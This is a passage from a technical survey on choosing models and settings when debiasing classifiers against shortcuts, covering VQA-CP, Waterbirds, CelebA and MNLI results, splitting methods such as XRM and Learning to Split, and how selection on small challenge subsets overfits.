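| Method | In-distribution | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
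| Random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty (published) | not reported | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

The inverted baseline beat every listed published method on yes/no and number questions, using only the first few words of each question and no image. It did well only where there were few possible answers, as the 1/(K − 1) formula predicts. After rare answers were dropped, K, the number of possible answers, was two for yes/no questions, three for number questions and 1,100 for the rest. The formula gives 100%, 50% and 0.1%, and the actual scores were 83.25%, 49.30% and 0.02%. The close match on number questions is partly luck, because the baseline doesn't completely rule out the common answer and some correct answers are not among the three.

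The random-image penalty illustrates the problem with selecting on the test set. Overall test accuracy was highest at λ = 12, but accuracy on "other" questions, which are hard to guess, was highest at λ = 5. Raising λ from 5 to 12 increased overall test accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered accuracy on "other" questions by 1.8 points and in-distribution accuracy by 5.0. On the held-out data, the model with λ = 12 scored 10.5 points below an ordinarily trained model. Retraining on VQA v2 would have hidden most of this gap by reducing it to 2.7 points.

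Selecting on test accuracy also affects the choice of stopping point. The ordinary model gets 43% on yes/no questions, which is worse than chance, so a model may score best on the test set when it has barely begun to learn. Teney and colleagues followed the usual practice of reporting the epoch with the highest test accuracy, a practice they call flawed, so their test figures are also oracle results.

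They recommended testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and focusing on "other" questions. When they trained on those questions alone, the random-image penalty raised test accuracy from 45.96% to at most 47.95%, and in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.25 points. The gain on all questions was much larger, at 16.6 points with λ = 12. They also asked researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods, repeat runs when differences are small, and check that a penalty's effect grows with its weight. For future benchmarks, they suggested including several kinds and degrees of shift and summarising results with more than one number.

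### Later work on visual question answering

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark that leaves the training data unchanged. They group questions by context, such as objects on walls, and separate the rare answers in each group (the tail) from the common ones (the head). The validation data also has a tail, so researchers don't need to select models on the test set. The tail is much like a challenge subset for the shortcut of giving a group's common answers.

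Kervadec and colleagues tested three debiasing methods designed for VQA-CP, and all of them reduced accuracy on both the head and the tail. With the product of experts, tail accuracy fell from 42.1% to 30.8% and head accuracy from 49.1% to 34.5%. *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) also reports that earlier methods did worse than the undebiased model on GQA-OOD, but its own method did better.

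In their work on mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues tuned on development sets drawn from the same shifted distribution as the test sets, which they call "not an ideal solution". To limit the influence of this data, they used a single setting for their method in all their experiments.

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided ordinary VQA v2 validation data into easy and challenge subsets, so the selection scores can be compared on real models. They searched the training data for simple patterns that predict an answer. For example, the words "what" and "sport" plus a racket in the image predict "tennis". Their challenge subset has 63,298 examples for which every matching pattern gives the wrong answer. The easy subset has 147,681 examples for which at least one matching pattern gives the right answer. The table shows UpDown, a model without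 debiasing, and four debiased versions of it. The means are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Overall | Easy | Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 63.52 | **76.69** | 33.91 | 55.3 |
| Learning from Failure | **63.57** | 76.60 | 34.27 | **55.4** |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 61.15 | 73.12 | 34.26 | 53.7 |
| The same, with synthesised examples | 53.55 | 62.08 | 34.36 | 48.2 |
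| Random-image penalty | 63.34 | 76.21 | **34.41** | 55.3 |

The four debiased models are within 0.15 points of each other on challenge accuracy, but their easy accuracies range from 62% to 77%. The version with synthesised examples beats Learning from Failure by 0.09 points on challenge accuracy, despite doing 14.5 points worse on easy examples. Selecting on the lower of the two accuracies gives the same ranking, because challenge accuracy is lower for every model. Selecting on their mean puts the version with synthesised examples last, and requiring overall accuracy within one point of the best would exclude it. Yet it had the highest VQA-CP score of the debiased models that Dancette and colleagues compared.

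There is still disagreement about whether developers should select on shifted data at all. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, list 16 debiasing methods for VQA-CP, 14 of which were selected on the test set. They argue that the shift should remain unknown until the final test, so developers should select on ordinary validation data. Their benchmark has nine test sets, each made of examples with rare answers for a different shortcut. They used it to compare ways of selecting UpDn (the same model as UpDown) and a version debiased with SSL, which balances the training data using mismatched images and questions. These are the average accuracies over the nine test sets:

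| Data used for selection | UpDn | UpDn with SSL |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted test data | 47.08 | 47.32 |
| Shifted validation data | 46.96 | 47.22 |
| Ordinary validation data | 46.80 | 45.62 |

SSL helps slightly when researchers select on shifted data but hurts when they select on ordinary data. Si and colleagues conclude that its apparent gain came from overfitting to the test set. However, they made the shifted validation data by dividing their ordinary validation set, which shares no examples with the test sets, and selecting on it preserved the gain. Ordinary accuracy may instead have been a poor guide to when to stop training the SSL model. But the gain is only about a quarter of a point, and the validation and test sets cover the same nine shortcuts.

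## Selecting when nobody has named the shortcut

So far, dividing data into easy and challenge examples has required someone who knew the shortcut and could write a rule for it or hide the right part of the input. When nobody knows the shortcut, developers can use the errors of an ordinary trained classifier instead. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, it gets most easy examples right and many challenge examples wrong, so its errors form a rough challenge subset.

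Most of this work uses images, and two datasets appear in nearly every paper. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Gender is the shortcut, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Both datasets have group labels, which researchers can ignore during development and then use to measure worst-group accuracy on the test data.

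### The splitting model must itself be selected

A classifier's errors are useful for splitting the development data only if it relies on the shortcut and has learned little else. Like a bias model, it can be too weak or too strong. Many of its errors are random if it is trained too little, while too much training lets it get the examples where the shortcut fails right, which puts them in the easy subset.

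In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) divided the Waterbirds data by the errors of a first model, then trained a second model with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The second model's worst-group accuracy depended on when they stopped training the first. It was 79% when they stopped at exactly the right time and 68% when they did not. Ordinary training gave 61%, and group DRO with human group labels gave 87%.

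Researchers usually choose the stopping time by trying several and comparing the worst-group accuracy of the resulting main models on validation data. This requires group labels, which the splitting model was supposed to replace. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a classifier briefly, then trains again with more weight on the examples the classifier got wrong. According to figures that Pezeshki and colleagues collected, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when researchers use group labels to choose its settings and 48.3% when they do not. Ordinary training without group labels gave 54.3%.

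Developers cannot choose the splitting model by its own accuracy, because a more accurate classifier may have learned more of the task. Choosing it by the main model's accuracy on the challenge subset is also risky, because that subset changes with the splitting model. In the earlier comparison of four scores, 10% of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut. Model A relies heavily on the shortcut, and model B relies on it less.

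| Splitting model | Challenge accuracy, model A | Challenge accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on exactly the exceptions | 50% | 75% |
| Errs at random | 92.3% | 90.3% |

With the perfect splitting model, model B scores highest. But a search over both debiasing and splitting models would pick model A with the useless splitting model, because that pair has the highest score in the table.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

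Tsirigotis and colleagues try to avoid this by limiting what the splitting model can learn. They first train an image network with self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. The network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. They then freeze the network and train a single linear layer on its output to predict the label, since a linear layer has little capacity to memorise exceptions.

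On one task, a linear classifier trained on the self-supervised features learned mostly the shortcut. The task uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and pairs each class with its own visual corruption. The corruption matches the class in 99% of the training images. The classifier was 98.9% accurate on ordinary validation data but only 36.5% accurate on test data where corruption and class were unrelated. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 94.0% and 75.4%, so the classifier had learned more of the real task.

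The splitting model also serves as the bias model. During training, Tsirigotis and colleagues add a correction to the main model's raw score for each label y:

η · log p(y | s)

Here s is the label that the splitting model predicts for the example, and p(y | s) estimates how often the true label is y when the splitting model predicts s. The setting η controls the strength of the correction. The method resembles product of experts, but it applies the same correction to all examples with the same s. At test time, the main model runs without the correction.

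They choose settings and the stopping point by average cell accuracy on tasks with many classes, and by the lowest cell accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have two classes each. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with those of other methods.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 78.0 ± 1.2 |
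| Tsirigotis and colleagues | None | 86.1 ± 1.5 | 86.5 ± 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5 ± 1.1 | 88.1 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The CelebA result is better evidence for the selection score than the Waterbirds result. MaskTune, which retrains a model with parts of the input masked, does equally well on Waterbirds without selecting on validation data. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues also replaced their self-supervised network with one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

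The Waterbirds validation data makes selection easier too. As Bao and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, the dataset's creators placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water in the validation and test images. About half of the validation examples are therefore challenge examples, so relying on the background lowers even ordinary accuracy. Developers who don't know the shortcut can't balance their data this way.

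#### How well the score predicts test accuracy

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score more directly on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They trained models with many randomly drawn settings and compared each model's selection score with its accuracy on balanced test data. The correlation was 0.819 (95% confidence interval 0.721–0.885) with the self-supervised splitting model and 0.690 (0.588–0.770) with one trained entirely on labels. The two intervals overlap slightly.

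They attribute the difference to the fully supervised model's ability to fit the whole training set. As a splitting model learns more of the task, more exceptions move into the easy cells, where its prediction matches the true label. If it got every validation example right, all the challenge cells would be empty and the score would be ordinary accuracy averaged over classes.

The splitting model's own settings are still chosen using the score it defines. Tsirigotis and colleagues draw 64 combinations of settings at random (128 for Waterbirds) and keep the one with the highest score. These include the main model's settings, how long to train the linear layer and, except on Waterbirds, how long to train the self-supervised network. A joint search like this could select a useless splitting model. The high correlation on CIFAR-10 suggests that this did not happen there, but they report no such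 test for Waterbirds or CelebA.

The selected training lengths are also a reason for caution. In all five configurations they list, the best length for the linear layer was at one end of the range they searched. It was the shortest for Waterbirds (50 steps, from a range of 50 to 5,000) and CelebA (10 epochs), and the longest for the other three tasks. The range, which people set in advance, therefore determined how long the splitting model trained.

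### Twin models that copy each other's mistakes

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, chooses the splitting model before any main model exists. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one of two identical classifiers, the twins, on each half.
2. During training, have each twin predict the labels of the other twin's half. When it is confident and wrong, replace the example's label with its prediction.
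3. Repeat with different settings, and keep the pair of twins that ends training with the most changed labels.
4. Mark every training and validation example that at least one of the chosen twins gets wrong, using the original labels.

The marked examples serve as the challenge subset. Combining the mark with the true label splits each class into two groups, which a developer can use for training, model selection or both.

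Splitting the training data between the twins keeps memorization from hiding exceptions to the shortcut, because each example is new to one twin. Changing labels makes the twins rely more on the shortcut. Suppose one twin confidently classifies a landbird on water as a waterbird. Once the label changes to "waterbird", the other twin trains on an example that supports the background shortcut, so it becomes more likely to make the same mistake on the first twin's half.

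The probability of changing a label depends on the twin's confidence p in its prediction and on the number of classes K:

(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

With two classes, a wrong prediction changes the label with probability 0.8 if its confidence is 90%, and with probability zero if its confidence is 50%. This keeps labels from changing at the start of training, when the twins' predictions are still near chance.

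On Waterbirds, nearly all the label changes occurred in the two smallest groups, which are the exceptions to the background shortcut. The number of changes levelled off during training, so nobody had to choose an exact stopping time. Settings that produced more changes tended to give the final model a higher worst-group accuracy. In one comparison of learning rates and weight penalties, the setting with the most changes led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and several very different settings did about as well.

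Selecting by the number of changed labels relies on confident mistakes coming from the shortcut, but wrong labels and unusual examples can cause them too. CrossSplit, an earlier method for handling label errors, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data and treats confident disagreement as a sign that the recorded label is wrong. A failed run can also produce a high count, so Pezeshki and colleagues discard settings for which the twins get every example of a class wrong.

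#### Comparison with human labels

Pezeshki and colleagues compared XRM's groups with human group labels and with no group labels. In the last case, they treated each class as a group and so selected models by worst-class accuracy. The ordinary-training columns below show the effect of selection alone, because ordinary training doesn't use groups. Group DRO uses the groups for both training and selection. All figures are worst-group accuracies on test data, measured with the human group labels and averaged over ten runs.

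| Dataset | Ordinary: none | Ordinary: human | Ordinary: XRM | Group DRO: none | Group DRO: human | Group DRO: XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MNLI (negation) | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
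| MetaShift | 64.2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

With group DRO, XRM averages 78.1% over the seven datasets and human labels average 70.1%, but this lead comes entirely from ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits. The human labels there record which of two collections a digit came from. Colour predicts the class in both collections, so the human labels do not identify the digits that break the pattern. On the other six datasets, the averages are 79.5% for XRM, 80.1% for human labels and 70.3% for no group labels. XRM therefore recovers nearly all the benefit of human labels on those six when a developer uses the groups for training as well as selection.

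The benefit is much smaller for selection alone. With ordinary training, XRM raises average worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 60.1%, and human labels raise it to 60.8%. This is partly because ordinarily trained candidates rely on the shortcut to similar degrees, so choosing well among them helps less.

XRM does worse as a selection tool on the two text datasets. On MNLI, it gains 1.2 points over worst-class selection, compared with 4.1 for human labels. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. XRM does 2.5 points worse than worst-class selection there, and its results vary by almost ten points between runs.

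The largest failure was also on CivilComments, with a training method that discards examples until all groups are the same size. Worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with human labels and 65.4% with classes alone. On MNLI, however, the same method did better with XRM's groups (72.0%) than with human labels (52.4%), and the human-label result varied by 26 points between runs.

XRM's groups can be useful even when they don't match the human ones. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Pezeshki and colleagues trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. XRM's two groups matched the styles fairly well for houses and not at all for dogs. Accuracy on the hardest style was still 77.3% with XRM's groups, compared with 77.7% with human labels, 71.6% with random groups and 72.6% with ordinary training.

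### When the easier feature is the right one

XRM assumes that whatever the twins learn most readily is the shortcut. This assumption is reasonable for backgrounds and negation words, but it can be wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured digits in two classes, where colour is easier to learn than shape and both partly predict the label. In the test data, one feature stays as reliable as before, while the other now usually indicates the wrong label.

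| Reliability in training | Feature that stays reliable | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same distribution of training data, as do the last two. XRM helps when shape is the right feature and hurts when colour is, and a developer cannot tell from the training data which case applies. A developer using XRM no longer needs to name the shortcut, but still needs a reason to think the easier feature is the wrong one.

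### Learning a division on which models fail

Bao and Barzilay define the challenge subset as the examples a model can't learn to predict from the rest of the data. Their method, Learning to Split, alternates between training two models, a splitter and a predictor. The splitter assigns each example to a training part or a testing part. The predictor trains on the training part and makes predictions for the testing part. The splitter then learns to keep the testing examples that the predictor got wrong and move the others to the training part. This repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing.

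Without restrictions, the splitter could make the predictor fail by giving it very few examples or only one class. Bao and Barzilay therefore penalise it for departing from a 75/25 division or changing the mix of labels. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy on the testing part was 79.4% with a random division and 27.8% with the learned one. The splitter was given no information about the known shortcut from negation words to contradiction, but it put most contradictions with negation words in the training part and most other examples with negation words in the testing part.

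The trained splitter can also divide validation data, so Bao and Barzilay used its groups to select models as well as to train them with group DRO. This gave worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MNLI. Ordinary training without group labels gave 64.8%, 41.1% and 60.4%, while group DRO with human labels reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%.

The method is slow because every round requires a new predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues measured about 20 hours for one run on Waterbirds, compared with 10 minutes for XRM. The method also has trouble telling exceptions from wrong labels. When Bao and Barzilay gave random wrong labels to 10% or 20% of the images in a set of handwritten digits, the splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the testing part. They warn that maximising accuracy on such a part would make a model memorise the errors.

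None of these methods can divide data that contains no exceptions. If every polar bear in the data stands on snow and every Samoyed dog on grass, background and animal predict the label equally well, and no example separates them. Tsirigotis and colleagues studied a similar case, using photographs of objects in six shapes and six colours. Each shape appeared in only some of the colours in training and validation. With three colours per shape, their method reached 80.5% on balanced test data, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. They credit self-supervised pretraining for the gain, because the splitting model identified colour poorly on this task.

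### Replacing only the selection step

It is hard to tell from most of these results how much the selection score contributed, because the researchers also changed the training. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), starts with an ordinarily trained network and retrains only the last layer, using validation data divided at random into two parts.

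The training examples are the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples from each class in the first part. High-loss examples are more often exceptions to the shortcut and low-loss examples more often follow it, so the combined set should be better balanced than the original data.

The second part is for choosing k and the other settings. An existing algorithm, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), uses the original model's predictions to divide this part into two "environments". It looks for a division in which the relation between predictions and labels differs strongly between the two. Ghaznavi and colleagues then divide each environment by label and select the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. They also ran the same training method with human group labels for selection. These are the worst-group accuracies:

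| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 47.4 ± 2.3 | 18.7 ± 2.0 |
| EVaLS, inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |
| EVaLS, human group labels | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |

Replacing human labels with inferred environments changes the results by at most 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the selection step can work without group labels on these three image datasets. Waterbirds is again an easy case, because the retraining and selection data both come from its balanced validation set.

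Human labels can be a worse guide than inferred environments when they cover only one of several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts, style and colour, and labelled only the style. Selecting models on inferred environments gave higher worst-group accuracy across both shortcuts than selecting on the style labels.

Ghaznavi and colleagues declare two text datasets, MNLI and CivilComments, out of scope for EVaLS. They measured how far the share of exceptions in a class differed between its two environments. The average difference was 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with strong shortcuts, but only 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the MNLI classes and 0.8 points for the smaller class in CivilComments. Environments this similar are little better than random halves. The researchers attribute the small differences to attributes that predict the label too weakly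 to show up clearly in the model's final layers.

XRM and Learning to Split both reach 72.1% on MNLI, better than ordinary training, so the failure is specific to this way of dividing the data. It still matters for text classifiers, because a developer without group labels could compute a worst-environment score on MNLI just as easily as on CelebA and would see no sign that the environments were uninformative.

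### Selecting on the worst class

The simplest option is to skip the splitting model and choose the candidate whose accuracy is highest on its worst class, which requires only ordinary labels. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) selects models this way, following the comparison of scores in *Change is Hard*. Its debiasing method looks for features shared by examples that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer predict the label.

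Worst-class accuracy works well when the exceptions noticeably lower the accuracy of one class. In CelebA, "blond" is the smaller class, and blond men are its exceptions. A model that treats being male as evidence against blond hair will do worse on the blond class. But easy examples can still dominate a class's accuracy. If 5% of a class are exceptions, improving accuracy on them from 50% to 75% raises the class's accuracy by only 1.25 points.

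Zheng and colleagues retrained every debiased model on one half of the validation data and selected on the other half, without group labels. Their method had the highest worst-group accuracy on all five datasets for which they report it:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Last-layer retraining with class labels | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
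| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with race and gender as the shortcuts. The results show that worst-class selection can find good models, including on text, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare it with other selection scores for the same candidates. On Waterbirds, simply retraining the last layer on validation data reaches 90.3%. Their own method improved little on Waterbirds when they used training data instead, which they attribute to the model already predicting most of that data correctly. Another likely reason is that the validation data has balanced backgrounds.

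### Group labels in current practice

Many recent methods still use group labels for validation. In October 2026, Jo, Kim and colleagues published *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which compares seven methods that need group labels only for validation data, including their own. Their method uses these labels to build a reference set from the validation examples that go against the shortcut. It then uses optimal transport, which calculates how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, to find training examples that resemble the reference set and give them more weight. It reaches worst-group accuracies of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

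Relying on a model's errors can reduce accuracy when some training labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues compared their method with AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples where the first model gives the given label a low probability. When they changed 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7%, while their method's fell from 90.9% to 89.4%. A mislabelled example has a high loss, like a true exception, but usually doesn't resemble the examples in the reference set. The reference set has to be representative and correctly labelled.

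Methods that use group labels "only for validation" can still use many of them. Bao and Barzilay count 1,199 labelled validation examples for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA and 82,462 for MNLI. They trained a model on these examples to predict the group label, used it to label the training data, and ran group DRO with the predicted labels. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MNLI, higher than all the earlier methods they tested that used the same labels only for selection. A developer with that many group labels can get more from them by also training on them.

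## How selection overfits a small challenge subset

The bias model that scores highest on a challenge subset may not be the best candidate. Each score depends on which challenge examples the developer happens to have and on the random seed of the training run, so picking the highest score favours candidates that scored well by chance.

### Few examples, few runs, many candidates

Suppose a main model would get a share p of all possible challenge examples right. On a sample of n examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

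√(p(1 − p)/n)

and falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For a model that is 84% accurate, the standard error is 0.4 points on MNLI's 9,815 matched development examples. For a model that is 95% accurate, it is 1.9 points on 126 examples.

Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same examples, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share q of a subset of n examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). When q is 10%, a two-point lead equals two standard errors only if the subset has about 1,000 examples. With 126 examples, the lead would have to be 5.6 points.

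Accuracy also varies between training runs. If its standard deviation is s, the average of r runs has a standard error of s/√r.

Choosing the best candidate then turns noise into a bias. If K candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average exceed the true accuracy by these amounts:

| Number of candidates (K) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 100 |
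|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score | 0.56σ | 1.27σ | 1.87σ | 2.51σ |

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias, because selection overfits to that variance. Ordinary accuracy varies little, but it is biased towards models that use the shortcut. Challenge accuracy removes that bias but has higher variance, because it discards most of the data.

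The trade is worthwhile when candidates differ a lot. In the earlier example with 100 challenge examples, model A scored 50% and model B 75%, a gap of nearly four standard errors even if the models had been scored on separate samples. Most candidate bias models differ by much less.

### The evidence-only winner

The challenge subset for the evidence-only shortcut probably has 126 examples, or 378 answers over three runs, judging by the averages that Zhao and colleagues report. A subset of 252 would also fit those averages, but only if all seven totals of correct answers happened to be even, which has a 1 in 128 chance.

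If the inference is right, the main model trained with BERT-tiny gave 363 correct answers out of 378 and the one trained with BERT-mini gave 359, so the choice between them depends on a difference of four answers.

The standard deviations between runs are mostly near 1.2 points, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 0.7. Multiplying that by 1.27 gives 0.9 points, the expected gap between the best of six equally good candidates and their average from run noise alone. BERT-tiny scored 1.4 points above the average. A gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one in ten such comparisons.

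The average scores of the six candidates have a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the candidates were identical, the pooled variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of 0.77, so these results give no good reason to prefer any of the six. Debiasing does help on these examples, since even the lowest-scoring candidate beats ordinary training by 5.8 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

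### Leads on the other shortcuts

The same calculation works for all five shortcuts. The standard errors below reflect only the variation between runs.

| Shortcut | Winner | Runner-up | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | BERT-base | Simple model | 2.04 | 0.53 |
| Evidence only | BERT-tiny | BERT-mini | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| All words in premise | BERT-tiny | BERT-mini | 2.24 | 2.86 |
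| Subsequence | BERT-mini | BERT-small | 3.07 | 5.03 |
| Negation | Simple model | BERT-tiny | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With three runs per candidate, the standard errors are rough, so a lead of less than about three standard errors is weak evidence. Only the claim-only winner has a lead at least that large.

On word overlap, some comparisons are still informative. BERT-tiny beats ordinary training by 16.7 points, or 4.5 standard errors, and the simple logistic regression model by 6.4 points, or 3.0 standard errors. The results support choosing a small BERT over logistic regression, but they aren't precise enough to choose between BERT-tiny and BERT-mini. The number of examples is probably not the main problem here. The averages are all consistent with three runs on 1,000 examples, although they would also be consistent with a different number of examples if each run's score had been rounded to one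 decimal place. With 1,000 examples, the standard error from sampling would be 1.6 points, about half the typical variation between runs.

BERT-base's lead on the claim-only subset is probably not random variation between runs, but it could have a cause other than capacity. Zhao and colleagues also used a BERT-base to pick the challenge examples. A bias model with the same architecture may err on similar training examples, and the main model learns most from the examples that the bias model gets wrong.

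### Why retraining changes challenge accuracy so much

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times without debiasing, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on MNLI's development data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the simplest of these examples, such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

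Too few test examples can't explain this. The word-overlap category has about 5,000 examples, and if each run's errors on them were independent, accuracy would vary by at most 0.6 points. The errors must be correlated. When the average correlation between examples is ρ, the variance between runs is approximately

(v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where v is the variance for a single example. As n grows, this approaches vρ rather than zero. A standard deviation of 12 points requires an average correlation of only about 0.07.

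Zhou, Nie and colleagues (*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, 2020) found this pattern in several test sets built to expose particular weaknesses. The largest variance between runs was more than 27 times that on the standard development data, and correlation between examples caused most of it. A challenge subset is likely to behave similarly because its examples are all exceptions to the same shortcut, so a run that relies on the shortcut will get many of them wrong together. Collecting more such examples won't remove this variation, but averaging over more runs will reduce it.

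McCoy, Min and Linzen's runs also differed in more than their test scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that did well on the word-overlap examples in separate basins of the loss from those that failed. In effect, training had found two kinds of solution that could not be distinguished by MNLI accuracy.

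Runs differ much less on ordinary data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points above average on the test data, so choosing seeds by validation score helped very little. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet also varied little between runs, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points, but the standard deviation was 0.257 points on a version of the test made of sketches. Jordan found larger real differences between runs on all three shifted test sets he tried, and does not know why.

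He also proves a lower bound on how much measured accuracy varies between runs. With n examples, k labels and an error rate e, the variance is at least e/(nk). For 126 examples, three labels and an error rate of 5.3%, the standard deviation is at least 1.2 points, close to what Zhao and colleagues observed on the evidence-only subset. Their runs may therefore have been about equally good in general and differed only on these examples. The bound assumes that a label chosen by 30% of runs, for example, is correct 30% of the time. That may not hold on a subset selected for another model's errors.

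A developer who deploys the trained main model keeps any real advantage from a lucky run. Zhao and colleagues' procedure instead uses the winning bias models in a new, combined training run, so that advantage is lost. Variation between runs is therefore noise for the purpose of choosing a bias model, even when the runs really differ.

### Gains that shrink on new data

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues provide a rare check on hidden data. On the hard examples in MNLI's mismatched development data, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points, from 77.55% to 79.23%. MNLI's organisers limit submissions to the test server, so the researchers submitted only their best debiased model and their best baseline. On the hidden hard test set, the gain was 1.1 points, from 75.75% to 76.83%. Overall accuracy rose slightly on the development data but not on the test set.

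Selection produces this kind of shrinkage, but a single comparison can't establish that it was the cause. The development hard set probably has around 4,000 examples. If the two models disagree in correctness on 10% of them, each gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the drop of 0.6 is well within sampling error. The hard sets also came from different splitting models. Still, most of the gain remained, on a subset about thirty times larger than the one inferred for Zhao and colleagues' evidence-only experiment.

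### Selecting with two examples per group

Delzer and Bender studied what happens when exceptions to the shortcut are extremely scarce. They used five image datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
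| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
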